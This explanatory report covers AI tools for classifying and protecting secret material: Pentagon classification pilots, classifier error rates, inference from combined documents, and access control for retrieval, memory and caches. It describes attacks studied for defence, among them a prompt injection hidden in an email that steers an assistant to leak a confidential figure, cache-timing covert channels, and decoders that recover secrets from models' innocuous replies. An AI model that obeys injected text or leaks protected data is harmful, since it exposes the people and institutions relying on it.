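The Pentagon hopes that AI will fix many of these errors. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memo on the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. According to Lawrence, the department is to begin a small-scale deployment within six months, with the Air Force's top civilian official in charge. In the memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in separate systems, slow innovation, and erode public trust by delaying the release of important information.

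According to an Air Force notice from August, hundreds of officials hold original classification authority, and they work with dated software that results in old documentation, high error rates and frequent over-classification. The notice puts the department's paper backlog at about 140 million pages. An error rate of 1% would mean wrong decisions on 1.4 million pages.

If the pilot succeeds, the memo would make ACME "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. That could mean a database of decisions officials have made, or a system that makes the decisions itself. A database would mainly fix outdated and conflicting guides, and a named person would still be responsible for each entry. If the system made the decisions, a model would be forecasting damage to national security. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which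 AI models the pilot would use.

It is also unclear how much of ACME existed when Feinberg wrote his memo. On 28 August, five weeks earlier, the Air Force was still asking vendors to show they had the technical maturity for the job, and gave them a week to reply (Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*). On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described a rollout meant to help the department manage its growing volume of classified material. The article is consistent with the October plan for a small first deployment, but does not show that the pilot has produced results.

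Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that the memo is right about over-classification and isolated data. Over-classified information can reach allies late or never. He thinks most information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much, but he worries about the rest. An automated system could misclassify information faster than people do, with nobody catching the errors, and material that moves quickly to allies becomes only as safe as their networks. He also questioned how short the pilot seemed.

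Earlier projects gave the software a smaller role. *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (The Defense Post, January 2023) reported on a tool that would tag documents with markings according to policies the customer could adjust. The Maryland researchers limited the software further, holding that it should help reviewers and never replace them. They objected to having one large model decide, because nobody could see which rule it had applied or fix one rule at a time. They proposed a separate model or search for each rule in a guide. In their demonstration on Vietnam-era text, one search looked for Agent Orange or napalm, another looked for references to neutral countries, and the screen showed the reason for each highlight.

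PIDB also describes a State Department model that scores each diplomatic cable. Cables scoring above 0.9 should stay classified, the department can declassify those below 0.1, and the rest go to further review. If the score were an accurate probability, a cable at the 0.1 threshold would have a one in ten chance of containing something that needs protection. Lowering that threshold would reduce the risk but send more cables to human reviewers.

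### How often models choose the right level

No error rates for ACME appear to be public, but researchers have tested other models on documents that once carried a real label. The most detailed figures come from Sariçiçek and Dener. They used 9,005 leaked US diplomatic cables and their own historical collection to train a classifier built on a fairly small language model, and held back a tenth of each set for the final test. They first removed the markings, because an early version of the model had relied on them. In one cable, a single character left over from a portion mark had influenced the result more than any word about the subject.

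The classifier matched the original level on 96.1% of the cables and 92.1% of the historical documents. The paper breaks down many of the errors between Secret and the levels below it:

| Collection | Original level | Documents tested | Model's label | Errors | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked cables | Secret | 66 | Confidential | 15 (23%) | Too low |
| Leaked cables | Secret | 66 | Unclassified | 0 | Too low |
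| Leaked cables | Confidential | 304 | Secret | 3 (1%) | Too high |
| Historical | Secret | 1,313 | Confidential | 27 (2%) | Too low |
| Historical | Confidential | 547 | Secret | 55 (10%) | Too high |

The classifier was 96% accurate, but it labelled nearly a quarter of the Secret cables too low. It did not label any Secret cable Unclassified, an error that would let the cable through a guard onto an unclassified network. But there were only 66 Secret cables, so a true rate of about 4% for this error could still have produced none. The classifier did label some Confidential cables Unclassified.

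The result also depended on the classifier's random starting point. Sariçiçek and Dener trained three copies from different starting points and combined their outputs. On the historical documents, one copy alone scored 70.8% and another 94.1%, a gap that the scores on a separate validation set had not indicated.

Large language models did much worse in the same study, with none exceeding 64.5%. The paper attributes this to a basic mismatch between generating text and choosing from fixed categories, but its evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. The three models tested were compressed versions of small models from 2024, and they were given only the opening of each document. The result is therefore a poor guide to what assistants in late 2026 can do.

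In September 2025, Gelbard and Hamilton reported tests on the DISC documents for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*. Their best model correctly labeled just over 70% of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest too low a label, since no level is higher. The figure is rough because DISC contains only 146 Top Secret documents. Gelbard and Hamilton warned that the dataset was small and the human labels uncertain, and they suggested giving future models the classification guides.

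On the easier task of separating classified from unclassified text, Bass and colleagues scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed documents and false alarms. In one disagreement, the archive labelled a line about reports on Taiwan's air defences Unclassified, but the model called it classified. Bass and colleagues blamed the human label after an internet search supported the view that such information is classified. But the model may have reacted only to the topic, and a line about a sensitive report can itself be harmless.

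All these scores measure agreement with the official who marked the document, so a model that reproduced every label, including the over-classifications, would score perfectly. A model can also score well by relying on cues that may not last. In the historical collection, the word "Zaire" made a Secret label more likely and "Brezhnev" made Top Secret more likely, but neither word would help classify documents about a programme that began last month. Authors who want a low label can also alter their text to mislead a classifier. Sariçiçek and Dener cite earlier work in which character-level changes cut one neural network's accuracy to 55%, but they did not test their own classifier against such changes.

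The studies offer almost no evidence about need-to-know because they test only classification levels. Sariçiçek and Dener even merged "Confidential, no foreign nationals" into plain Confidential. A model could score 100% on their test and still be unable to tell that one document belongs to the Iraq compartment and another to the China compartment.

### Facts that are secret only together

Even if every document is labeled correctly, those labels may not cover what the documents reveal together. Under the executive order, a compilation of unclassified items may be classified if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and is not already revealed by the separate items.

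Suppose the office adds three documents to its store, all Unclassified and in no compartment. E is a catering order for 40 extra people at a small airfield from 3 to 12 May. F is a newsletter that says a certain 40-person unit will miss the sports day on 8 May. G is a public notice closing the airspace around the airfield on the night of 9 May. A classification guide says the time and place of the unit's operations are Secret. Ben asks the assistant what is happening at the airfield in May, and it replies that the unit will probably fly from there on the night of the 9th.

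None of the three documents contains that sentence. Writing U for Unclassified and ∅ for an empty set of compartments, the combined label is

(U, ∅) ⊕ (U, ∅) ⊕ (U, ∅) = (U, ∅)

The answer should be at least Secret, and the software has labelled it Unclassified without making any error in the calculation. Bass and colleagues therefore treat the highest label among the parts as a lower bound. If δ gives the level of a document d and of each paragraph p in it, then

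δ(d) ≥ max δ(p)

The formula does not determine how far above the bound the right level lies, and no other formula that uses only labels can. Three canteen menus have the same labels as E, F and G, so any such formula must treat the two sets alike. It either fails to protect the unit's flight or classifies the menus. A person or a program can tell the sets apart only by reading the text and checking it against what the guide protects.

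A guide can list combinations its author foresaw, and software can refuse to put a whole listed combination in one context. But a store of 10,000 documents contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three, so nobody can review them all in advance. Ben could also ask about each document in a separate session and draw the conclusion himself.

Separate networks do not help, because E, F and G all belong on the unclassified one. Noninterference does not help either, because it limits the influence of more highly classified inputs, and there are none here.

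Pentagon officials worried about aggregation soon after they began adopting language models. In February 2024, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who then led the department's generative AI task force, told a conference that he had already heard the question roughly five times that day. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* quotes him as saying that he could not officially call it a problem yet but could "theorize pretty confidently" that unclassified data can add up to something classified. He said the issue predated generative AI, but models could draw on more information, faster. His examples were operational details that together give a unit's location and timing, and maintenance manuals that reveal more in combination than anyone intended. His team was writing a classification guide for language models.

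Lugo also doubted whether one could trust a model's apparent secret to be real. This uncertainty makes the assistant's answers harder to check. Its statement about 9 May, for example, is a guess. A checker without access to the unit's plans cannot tell a correct guess from a false one, and if it blocks both, it withholds a lot of harmless speculation. Giving the checker access to the plans would mean storing Secret information on the unclassified network. If it then blocked only the correct guesses, each refusal would confirm that the guess was correct.

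Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024), who work for a US defence contractor, apply the same concern to a model that learns from an organisation's data. In *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?*, they warn that such a model may connect facts that no document links, until its classification has to rise so far that its intended users can no longer use it. They also report an experiment in which a language model defeated deliberate obfuscation. This is relevant but weaker evidence, because recovering a disguised fact is a different task from inferring one that nobody wrote down. They advise starting with separate environments that have fewer users, which reduces the number of facts the model can combine but also removes much of the assistant's value.

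Faster declassification could make the problem worse. Wallin pointed out to Lawrence that an adversary can piece together sensitive information from separate releases, and a system such as ACME may speed up those releases. A reviewer who considers E, F and G one at a time can clear each correctly and still disclose the flight. Once all three are public, restricting Ben's assistant does little good, because a foreign intelligence service can put the same documents into its own model. To protect the flight, the office would have had to withhold at least one of the three documents.

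## Limiting retrieval, memory and caches to what the reader may see

Suppose every label in the office is correct and documents A, B, C and D sit in one store on one network. The assistant should let Ben search everything he may read, and C should never affect what he gets. Ordinary software can do most of this filtering by comparing labels before the model reads any text. But an assistant also draws on saved notes and stored results of earlier work, which a label check on the document store doesn't cover.

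### From question to answer

Retrieval software prepares for searches in advance. It cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the software converts it the same way and finds the k closest passages, where k is often five or ten. With access control, a question from Ben goes through these steps:

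1. Ben logs in, and the software looks up his label, Secret/Iraq, China.
2. It selects the passages whose labels his label dominates, then drops any whose list of permitted readers leaves him out. If no list excludes him, passages from A, B and D remain.
3. It searches only those passages and takes the k closest to his question.
4. It places them in the context.
5. The model writes an answer, and the software gives it the combined label of everything in the context.
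6. When the session ends, the software erases the conversation and the retrieved passages.

The software has to take Ben's identity from the login, because if it relied on the conversation, he could get C by typing that he was Ana. The session also has to end at the right moment. If Ben uses B in the morning and keeps the session open, B is still in the context when he asks for a note to Ana in the afternoon.

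### Filtering before the search

A simpler design searches the whole store, puts whatever it finds in the context and instructs the model to ignore passages that Ben may not see. The instruction may make words from C less likely to appear in the answer, but C is still in the context, and nobody can prove that it has no effect. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) argues that checking the finished answer comes too late, because the model has already read the secret. The check can also miss the problem, since a model may give an acceptable answer even when forbidden text is in its context.

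Another design searches the whole store, then removes the forbidden passages before the model sees them. This keeps C out of the context, but C can still affect Ben's results. Suppose seven of the ten passages closest to his question about the port come from C. The filter removes them, and Ben gets an answer based on the other three. If his other answers usually draw on ten passages, he can guess that the store holds something about the port that he may not read.

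Let S be all the passages in the store, P the ones Ben may read and q his question. The two designs return

filter first: top_k(q, S ∩ P)

filter last: top_k(q, S) ∩ P

Adding C to the store or deleting it leaves S ∩ P unchanged, so Ben's results don't change, as noninterference requires. If the filter runs last, C can push permitted passages out of the top k. Where it can, Liu's system puts the permitted audiences into the query, which also fills the context with usable facts instead of leaving gaps. When a user looks up a record by name, the system returns the same "not found" whether the record doesn't exist or the user may not see it.

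The argument holds only if forbidden passages do not affect the ranking of permitted ones. Some search engines weight a word by how rare it is in the whole store, so a hundred new Top Secret reports about the port could reorder Ben's results. To prevent this, the software has to compute such statistics separately for each group of readers.

### Everyone who will read the answer

Filtering by the asker's permissions is not enough when someone else receives the answer. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, proposes that every recipient of an output must be authorised to see all the information that influenced it. The rule also covers the documents used to train a model.

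In their main scenario, Bob, who has no access to Alice's files, sends her an ordinary-looking message, and she asks an email assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her mailbox with her permissions. Hidden text in Bob's message (a prompt injection) steers it to a confidential figure and leads it to include the figure in the reply as an innocent detail. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it. Every permission check succeeds because Alice is entitled to read the figure. Under the all-recipients rule, the software would also have checked Bob's permissions and kept the figure out of the context.

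The rule's main advantage over detecting bad instructions is that it doesn't require judging whether Bob is hostile. Alice's manager might send almost the same request for good reasons, and the software can tell the two requests apart by looking up who sent them. The rule also covers accidental disclosure, where nobody is attacking but the assistant includes a detail that Bob should not have.

If P(u) is the set of documents that user u may read, a text for a group of readers R may draw on

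P(R) = the intersection of P(u) for every u in R

For the four documents, going by labels alone, this gives:

| Readers of the text | Documents the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| Ana | A, C, D |
| Ben | A, B, D |
| Ana and Ben | A, D |
| Ana, Ben and a colleague with no clearance | D |

This agrees with the older rules for combining labels, because a reader's label dominates a combined label exactly when it dominates each label that went into it. Bhatt and colleagues run the check earlier, before the model reads anything, and they include people other than the user. For a shared document, they check everyone with permission to read it.

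They allow one exception, when Alice reviews drafts before sending them. She may then explicitly consent to the use of something Bob can't read. An assistant that sends messages by itself must leave such material out. The exception suits a company, where Alice may be free to share her own files. Ana isn't free to share C, because releasing any of it to Ben requires a downgrade. A classified system would therefore need the rule without the exception.

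The strict rule makes some drafts worse. If Ana asks for a note to Ben about the port, the assistant can use only A and D, so it writes that the port is open, even though C reports that it is closed. If Ana types a correction, she puts information from C into the context herself, which a retrieval filter can't prevent. When recipients are outside the organisation, the assistant may have almost no information it can use.

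The list of recipients can also grow after the check. If Ben forwards the note, or someone adds a reader to a shared document, the original check doesn't cover the new person. The text therefore has to keep its combined label, and the software has to check that label again whenever someone new opens the text.

### Split document libraries

Some US intelligence and defence systems go further and keep documents for different groups in separate libraries. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a private library of classified reports related to her work and passes what it finds to a commercial model on secure servers. Neither the library nor the model's training data contains classified documents about China, so the system has no classified material to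 draw on if she asks about Chinese military technology. Many such systems erase the questions and answers when the session ends.

In Ana and Ben's office, each of the four labels would get its own library. Ana's account would connect to the Unclassified, Secret/Iraq and Top Secret/Iraq libraries, and Ben's to the Unclassified, Secret/Iraq and Secret/China ones. For a text they will both read, the assistant would search only the Unclassified and Secret/Iraq libraries. If Ben's session has no connection to the library that holds C, a mistake in a filter can't show him a passage from it. The libraries can still share one model, which makes them much cheaper than separate networks. But like separate networks, they don't enforce need-to-know between people with access to the same label.

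Most of what German reports about these systems comes from people who build or sell them. The example of the Iraq analyst comes from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for such libraries. Ask Sage, which sells the interface that users type into, had subscriptions from 14,000 teams across 27 government agencies. Those subscriptions are good evidence of demand, but German gives no figures for how often a search returns something it shouldn't. A Pentagon official declined to discuss the architecture planned for the department's own platform. Emily Harding, who doesn't sell the product, is a former CIA analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She calls the problem "kind of a Catch-22" because an assistant with too much information is dangerous and one with too little can't do its job.

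### Permissions that are too broad

Filters and libraries both enforce whatever permissions are already set. Companies that adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's files and email, have learned how poor those permissions can be. Microsoft says Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to see, but John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that this is often much more than the employer meant to allow. Some sites are open to all staff, some links are public, and old group memberships can go unchecked for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

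The excess permissions existed before the assistant. Finding a salary list in a badly organised file system used to take hours of dull searching, which deterred most people. Michael Bargury, a founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on this friction and that agents don't get tired or frustrated. He has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury gives no count, and his company sells protection against the problem. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, July 2026) reports a survey by another vendor, CoreView, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. The survey measures security leaders' worry, which is weaker evidence than a count of leaks.

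Every user of a system-high government network is cleared for everything on it, so a filter that checks only clearances lets every passage through, which would give every user access as broad as Manning's. To enforce need-to-know, an office has to write narrower reader lists before it switches the assistant on. It can also hide whole sites from the assistant, as Microsoft lets its customers do, though the assistant then can't use that material even for people who need it.

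### The Copilot labelling failure

In early 2026, Copilot also failed to apply a rule that customers had set correctly. Organisations can mark an email "confidential" and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was ignoring the policy. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders in an advisory on 3 February. Other folders appeared unaffected. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, and TechInformed reports that it had reached most affected environments by 20 February. Microsoft's public incident notices don't include the number of organisations or emails involved, or the date the error began.

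Microsoft confirmed the failure in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. It said Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that the user had written, but that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. By Microsoft's account, then, Copilot Chat enforced users' access permissions but failed to enforce the confidentiality labels on their emails.

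In a classified office, the same error could do more damage. Suppose Ana has a draft email based on C, and the software should keep it out of anything she writes for Ben. If the label check skips her Drafts folder, the assistant can use the draft in her note to Ben, and her permissions won't stop it because she wrote the draft. The incident also shows that a system-level safeguard can fail even when the model works correctly. Testing could have caught the error, and Office365ITPros remarks that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test.

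A smaller weakness is that the policy can reveal that a document exists even when it protects the content. Office365ITPros sent a confidential message about a fictitious Project Bunny and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. This was harmless because the tester had written the message. In a store that Ana and Ben share, Ben would learn from the same reply that a document about the project existed.

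### Access that has ended

Permissions also change. The problems Bhatt and colleagues leave for future work include access lists that change or are incorrect. To search quickly, many systems copy each document's access list into the search index and refresh the copy on a schedule. If Ben leaves the Iraq compartment at nine in the morning and the index refreshes at midnight, the assistant will keep giving him passages from A for fifteen hours. Checking the live list whenever the software reads a passage avoids the delay but makes each search slower.

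Software can record that something is no longer valid and still fail to act on that record. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems that store memories for agents. Each system was loaded with a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question, and the results were given to an agent. Two of the systems returned both policies. They ranked the withdrawn policy above the current one in every scenario, and the agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents saw the text of both policies but not the mark showing that one was invalid. Although these tests concerned outdated facts rather than withdrawn permissions, an access list fails in the same way if the software updates it but doesn't check it when data is read.

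Even a live check does not remove the notes that Ben's assistant made while he still had access. A saved summary of A can remain after he loses access to the Iraq compartment, because the summary is a separate item with no access list of its own. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by running the same history three ways, with a collaborator who keeps access to a project, loses it, or loses and regains it.

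The remedy is to record every source that went into each note and withdraw the note when the reader loses access to any of them. How much this removes depends on how many sources each note combines. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Ameur and colleagues in which deleting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations also erased 73% of the saved notes when each note summarised a whole session, but 3.8% when each covered four turns. The assistant's score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session notes and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn notes. Short notes with few sources make it much easier to revoke access, for the same reason that they slow label creep.

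### Memory pooled between users

Assistants vary in how they separate users' notes. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account. Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to their own agents, keeps everyone's notes in the same physical store and separates them with tags for the user, agent, session and application. A search with one user's tag should return only that user's notes, so the separation depends on every search applying the tag correctly.

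Without such a filter, a search for similar text will readily return one person's text to another, because colleagues ask similar questions. *MemLeak* (Mudgal and colleagues, 2026), as Lin and colleagues summarise it, traced leaks between users to searches of pooled memory that returned someone else's entries. In experiments with invented users, any one of three measures could prevent these leaks: dividing the store, filtering by owner before the search, or checking the owner of each entry returned.

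In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), an agent worked on 115 tasks in a simulated shop with 53 customers, using notes from 910 earlier sessions. For 86 of the tasks, or about three-quarters, the five closest notes included another customer's record. The agent entered other customers' accounts no more often than it did without memory, but in a classified system the breach occurs as soon as one person's record enters the context for another person's question.

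A filter on searches may also not cover other ways of reading the stored records. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a system that divided its agents into groups and let only more trusted agents read other groups' records. A less trusted agent could still fetch another group's record if it had the record's ID, because direct lookups checked only which customer the agent belonged to. The developers fixed the error on 31 May 2026, and all 36 repeat attempts then failed. As with Copilot's folders, a rule existed but one route to the data did not apply it.

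Limiting access is harder when a system is designed to combine users' information in shared notes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one member's preferred crystallography methods and writes them into a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals that member's unpublished work. The reusable playbooks on GenAI.mil could expose a personnel officer's files in the same way.

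Liu's answer is to store each memory with the set of people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If V is the set of people who will see the next reply, and Aud(m) is the audience of memory m, then m may enter the context only if

V ⊆ Aud(m)

If Ana tells the assistant something in private, its audience is Ana alone. If she and Ben discuss something with the assistant, its audience is both of them. The assistant can later use both items when Ana works alone, but only the second when Ben is present. When the software can't establish who is present, it uses only public items. Recording an item's audience is closer to need-to-know than a clearance is, because it records whom someone chose to tell.

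In Liu's tests, no forbidden fact entered the context in any of 79 invented scenarios, including 16 in which the audience was uncertain. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule, so the tests mainly show that the software applies it. The design assumes a personal assistant whose owner belongs to every audience and can see everything, but Ana and Ben's office should have no such person. The rule doesn't work for summaries that draw on several audiences, because the software can't determine which part came from whom, so Liu's system withholds them from everyone except the owner.

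### Answers and computations kept for reuse

A cache stores finished work so that a computer doesn't have to repeat it. The simplest kind for an assistant saves the result of a tool call, such as a database search. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on a personal engineering blog, describes the usual mistake, in which the software files each result under the search terms but not under who searched. If Ana searches for "port closures" and Ben later searches for the same words, he gets her results from the cache. The database would have refused Ben's request but never received it. Filing each result under the reader's label and identity as well as the search terms prevents this.

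Many services also keep a less visible cache. As a model reads its context, it computes intermediate numbers for each fragment of text, and these depend on all the text before that fragment. The service saves the numbers and reuses them when another context begins with exactly the same text, such as the standing instructions. If Ben's context reuses numbers from Ana's, the model gains no information, because it would have computed the same numbers anyway, but its reply starts sooner. Ben can therefore submit a guess at the opening of Ana's context and learn from the speed of the reply whether she used that text recently. A Trojan horse in Ana's session could also use this difference in speed as a covert channel by loading one of two agreed texts.

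Reusing the numbers in a different context is riskier. Suppose Ana's assistant reads C and then D, and the software saves the numbers for D, which carry traces of C. If the software later inserts them into Ben's context to save time, an inspector reading the text there would see D but not C. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which a model made different decisions with saved numbers than with numbers freshly computed from the same visible text, because the saved ones carried information from their original context.

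Saved numbers therefore need the combined label of everything the model had read when it computed them. For D in Ana's session, that label is Top Secret/Iraq. Keeping a separate cache for each label stops both kinds of leak between labels, but it uses more memory and repeats work. Two people with the same label but different duties would each need their own cache.

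## What leaks from material already in the model's context

Retrieval filters protect document C by keeping it out of Ben's context, but they don't help when C is in the context for a good reason. Suppose Ana's assistant has read C, which reports that an Iraqi port has closed, and drafts her reply to an email from Ben about a delivery. Under the labelling rules, the draft needs a downgrade before it can go to Ben, even if it doesn't mention the port. This rule would be needlessly strict if a model could read a secret and then write as though it hadn't, but most of the models researchers have tested could not do this.

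### What noninterference requires of a model

For a model, noninterference is a condition on the probabilities of its replies. Let M(r | p, s) be the probability that the model gives reply r to Ben's message p when its context contains the secret s. The model satisfies noninterference if

M(r | p, s) = M(r | p, s′) for every message p, every reply r and every two secrets s and s′

One of the two secrets can be a blank page. The condition also covers long exchanges, because differences too small to notice in one reply can add up over fifty. In that case, p stands for all of Ben's messages and r for all the replies.

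A reply that never mentions the port still violates this condition if the model would have been more or less likely to write it had the port been open. Nothing in a model's design prevents such differences. A test that finds one proves a violation, but testing can't prove that none exists, because nobody can try every message and every way of reading the replies.

### Recovering a number the model refused to reveal

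Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, turned the condition into a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger puts a secret in a model's context.
2. The attacker sends k messages from a permitted set and reads the replies.
3. The attacker guesses whether some statement about the secret is true.

Before the game, the attacker puts secrets of their own choosing into the same model, collects its replies and learns how they vary with the secret. In the game, the best guess is the answer b, yes or no, that makes the observed replies most likely:

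P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b)

If the model satisfied noninterference, this product would be the same for both answers, and the attacker would learn nothing from the replies.

In the main experiment, the secret was a numeric code, and Fairoze and colleagues asked for each digit instead of a yes or no. They tested eight commercial models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They told each model never to reveal the code, hint at it or encode it. They first asked for the code outright, in five ways ranging from a polite question to a demand for the full instructions. None of the 160 requests produced the code.

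They then sent harmless requests that every model accepts, such as a request for 20 random numbers, a recipe or a made-up box score. For each model and code length, they drew 1,000 codes and collected ten replies to each request. As the decoder, they used a small language model, which they trained on most of these replies with an adapter (a small set of extra weights). The decoder then estimated each digit of the code from replies it had not seen before.

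The decoder recovered every two-digit code in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1% by chance. With four digits, it recovered 82% of the codes from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% by chance. To reach 82% on Opus, the attacker decoded the first digit, then asked for random numbers beginning with that digit, and continued in this way through the code. Without this step, the decoder recovered only 44% of the codes from Opus. With eight digits, it got 41% of the individual digits right for Gemini, compared with 10% by chance.

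These figures are for the most revealing request and the best decoder for each model. Lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing revealed nothing detectable about a two-digit code. The two-digit test was also fairly easy because the decoder had trained on every code in it, whereas the test codes behind the 82% result were new to the decoder. Shuffling the codes in the training data removed nearly all of the decoder's advantage, so it must have been using a real signal.

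A second experiment, closer to office work, used 178 real requests from public chat logs and a one-digit secret. The researchers deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them, but the decoder still identified the secret from Opus's replies 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All six models in this test leaked some information, and for GPT-5.4 the clearest sign was the length of its replies. Ben would need even less information than a digit, since he only has to learn whether the port is open or closed.

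### How avoiding a secret gives it away

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leak comes from the model's effort to comply. A model with an instruction to protect the code 47 tends to leave 47 out of its lists of random numbers, and a decoder can detect the gap. They measure this suppression as

1 − (rate at which the model produces the secret) ÷ (rate expected by chance)

The score is 1 if the model never produces the code and 0 if it produces the code as often as any other number. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so it produced the code a little over a third as often as expected by chance.

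Several results support this explanation. When the context held other numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered only the protected one. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the code more also leaked more. For Opus, the decoder got 64% of the digits right under a long, formal confidentiality policy but did no better than chance under the instruction "Keep it private". An office that responds to a leak with sterner instructions could therefore make the leak worse. However, the decoder was trained on replies given under a different instruction, and one trained on the short instruction might have done better. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wording made little difference.

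Suppression is probably only part of the cause. The correlation across models comes mainly from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak, and it doesn't explain why some models in the first group leak more than others. GPT-5.4 suppressed the code more than Opus did but leaked less. Avoiding the code is also too weak a signal on its own. If a model picked two-digit numbers evenly and wrote ten grids of 30, about five of the hundred possible numbers would be missing by chance, so the decoder must also be using other changes.

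The decoder never beat chance on codes of four or more digits for two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. Both barely suppressed the code, yet they refused every direct request for it. A model can therefore decline to state a secret without visibly avoiding it elsewhere, which suggests that better training could reduce this leak. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training a model to produce a short code exactly as often as any other number. But for secrets in ordinary language, nobody can list every phrase whose frequency would have to stay the same.

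The attack works only if the attacker knows the code's length, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The instruction must also single out the protected value, because a general request for discretion gives the model nothing particular to avoid. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since preparing the four-digit attack on Opus took 200,000 queries and about $5,000, and the resulting decoder would work against anyone using the same model.

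All eight models are now out of date. xAI retired both Grok models on 15 May 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer generations of theirs. The experiment doesn't show how much the newer models leak, but its results give no reason to expect greater capability alone to stop the leaks.

### Secrets that shape ordinary prose

Attackers can also learn about secrets that aren't numbers. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random sets of 15 memories about an invented user and had it write routine messages. A decoder then judged whether a particular memory had been in the context. One email explaining a change in productivity mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, so any reader could infer that memory. The email didn't mention that the user had read two books on adoption, but the decoder correctly detected that memory too.

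The decoder recognised 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent, a difference, or advantage, of 0.319. An ordinary model that looked for explicit mentions had an advantage of 0.058. When set to the same false-alarm rate as that model, the decoder found 14% of the memories and the model found 8%. An attacker could use the decoder to form suspicions but seldom to confirm them. The test covered only one user profile. The attack still matters for compartments, where even the fact that Ana's assistant has read about a subject can be sensitive.

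Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect in fiction. They gave seven models a secret word and asked each to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. A model then read two stories and had to pick the one written with a given word. Although the word never appeared in the stories, the reader chose correctly 64–79% of the time for five of the seven models, compared with 50% by chance. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, given the word "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

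Telling the models to avoid every association with the word made most of them write stories conspicuously far from it. When told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds away in his car. The reader now picked the right story only 25% of the time for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4. An attacker who knew about this tendency could choose the other story and be right 75% of the time for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4.

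Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models kept repeating the same ones. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. An output that doesn't change with the secret satisfies noninterference, but it is of little use. Five-paragraph essays leaked for only one of the five models tested on them, which suggests that a rigid structure reduces the leak. Holtzman and West caution that their secrets were single words and their tasks creative, so a logistics report might leak less than a story.

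The accidental leakage in all these experiments is small compared with what a model can reveal when hostile text instructs it to pass on a secret, as Fairoze and colleagues also showed.

### Facts the reader can work out

A reader can sometimes infer protected information without a trained decoder. If Ana's assistant tells Ben to "allow two extra days for the road route", he may conclude that the port is closed.

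In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leak in newer models. They built 950 test cases by combining ten invented people, ten sensitive facts such as diabetes or debt, and ten routine tasks such as booking a hotel. The model read the person's stored memories and answered a message on their behalf. Another model, standing in for a curious recipient, saw only the reply and made at most three guesses about the person. In one case the reply asked for a refrigerator to store insulin, and the recipient guessed diabetes.

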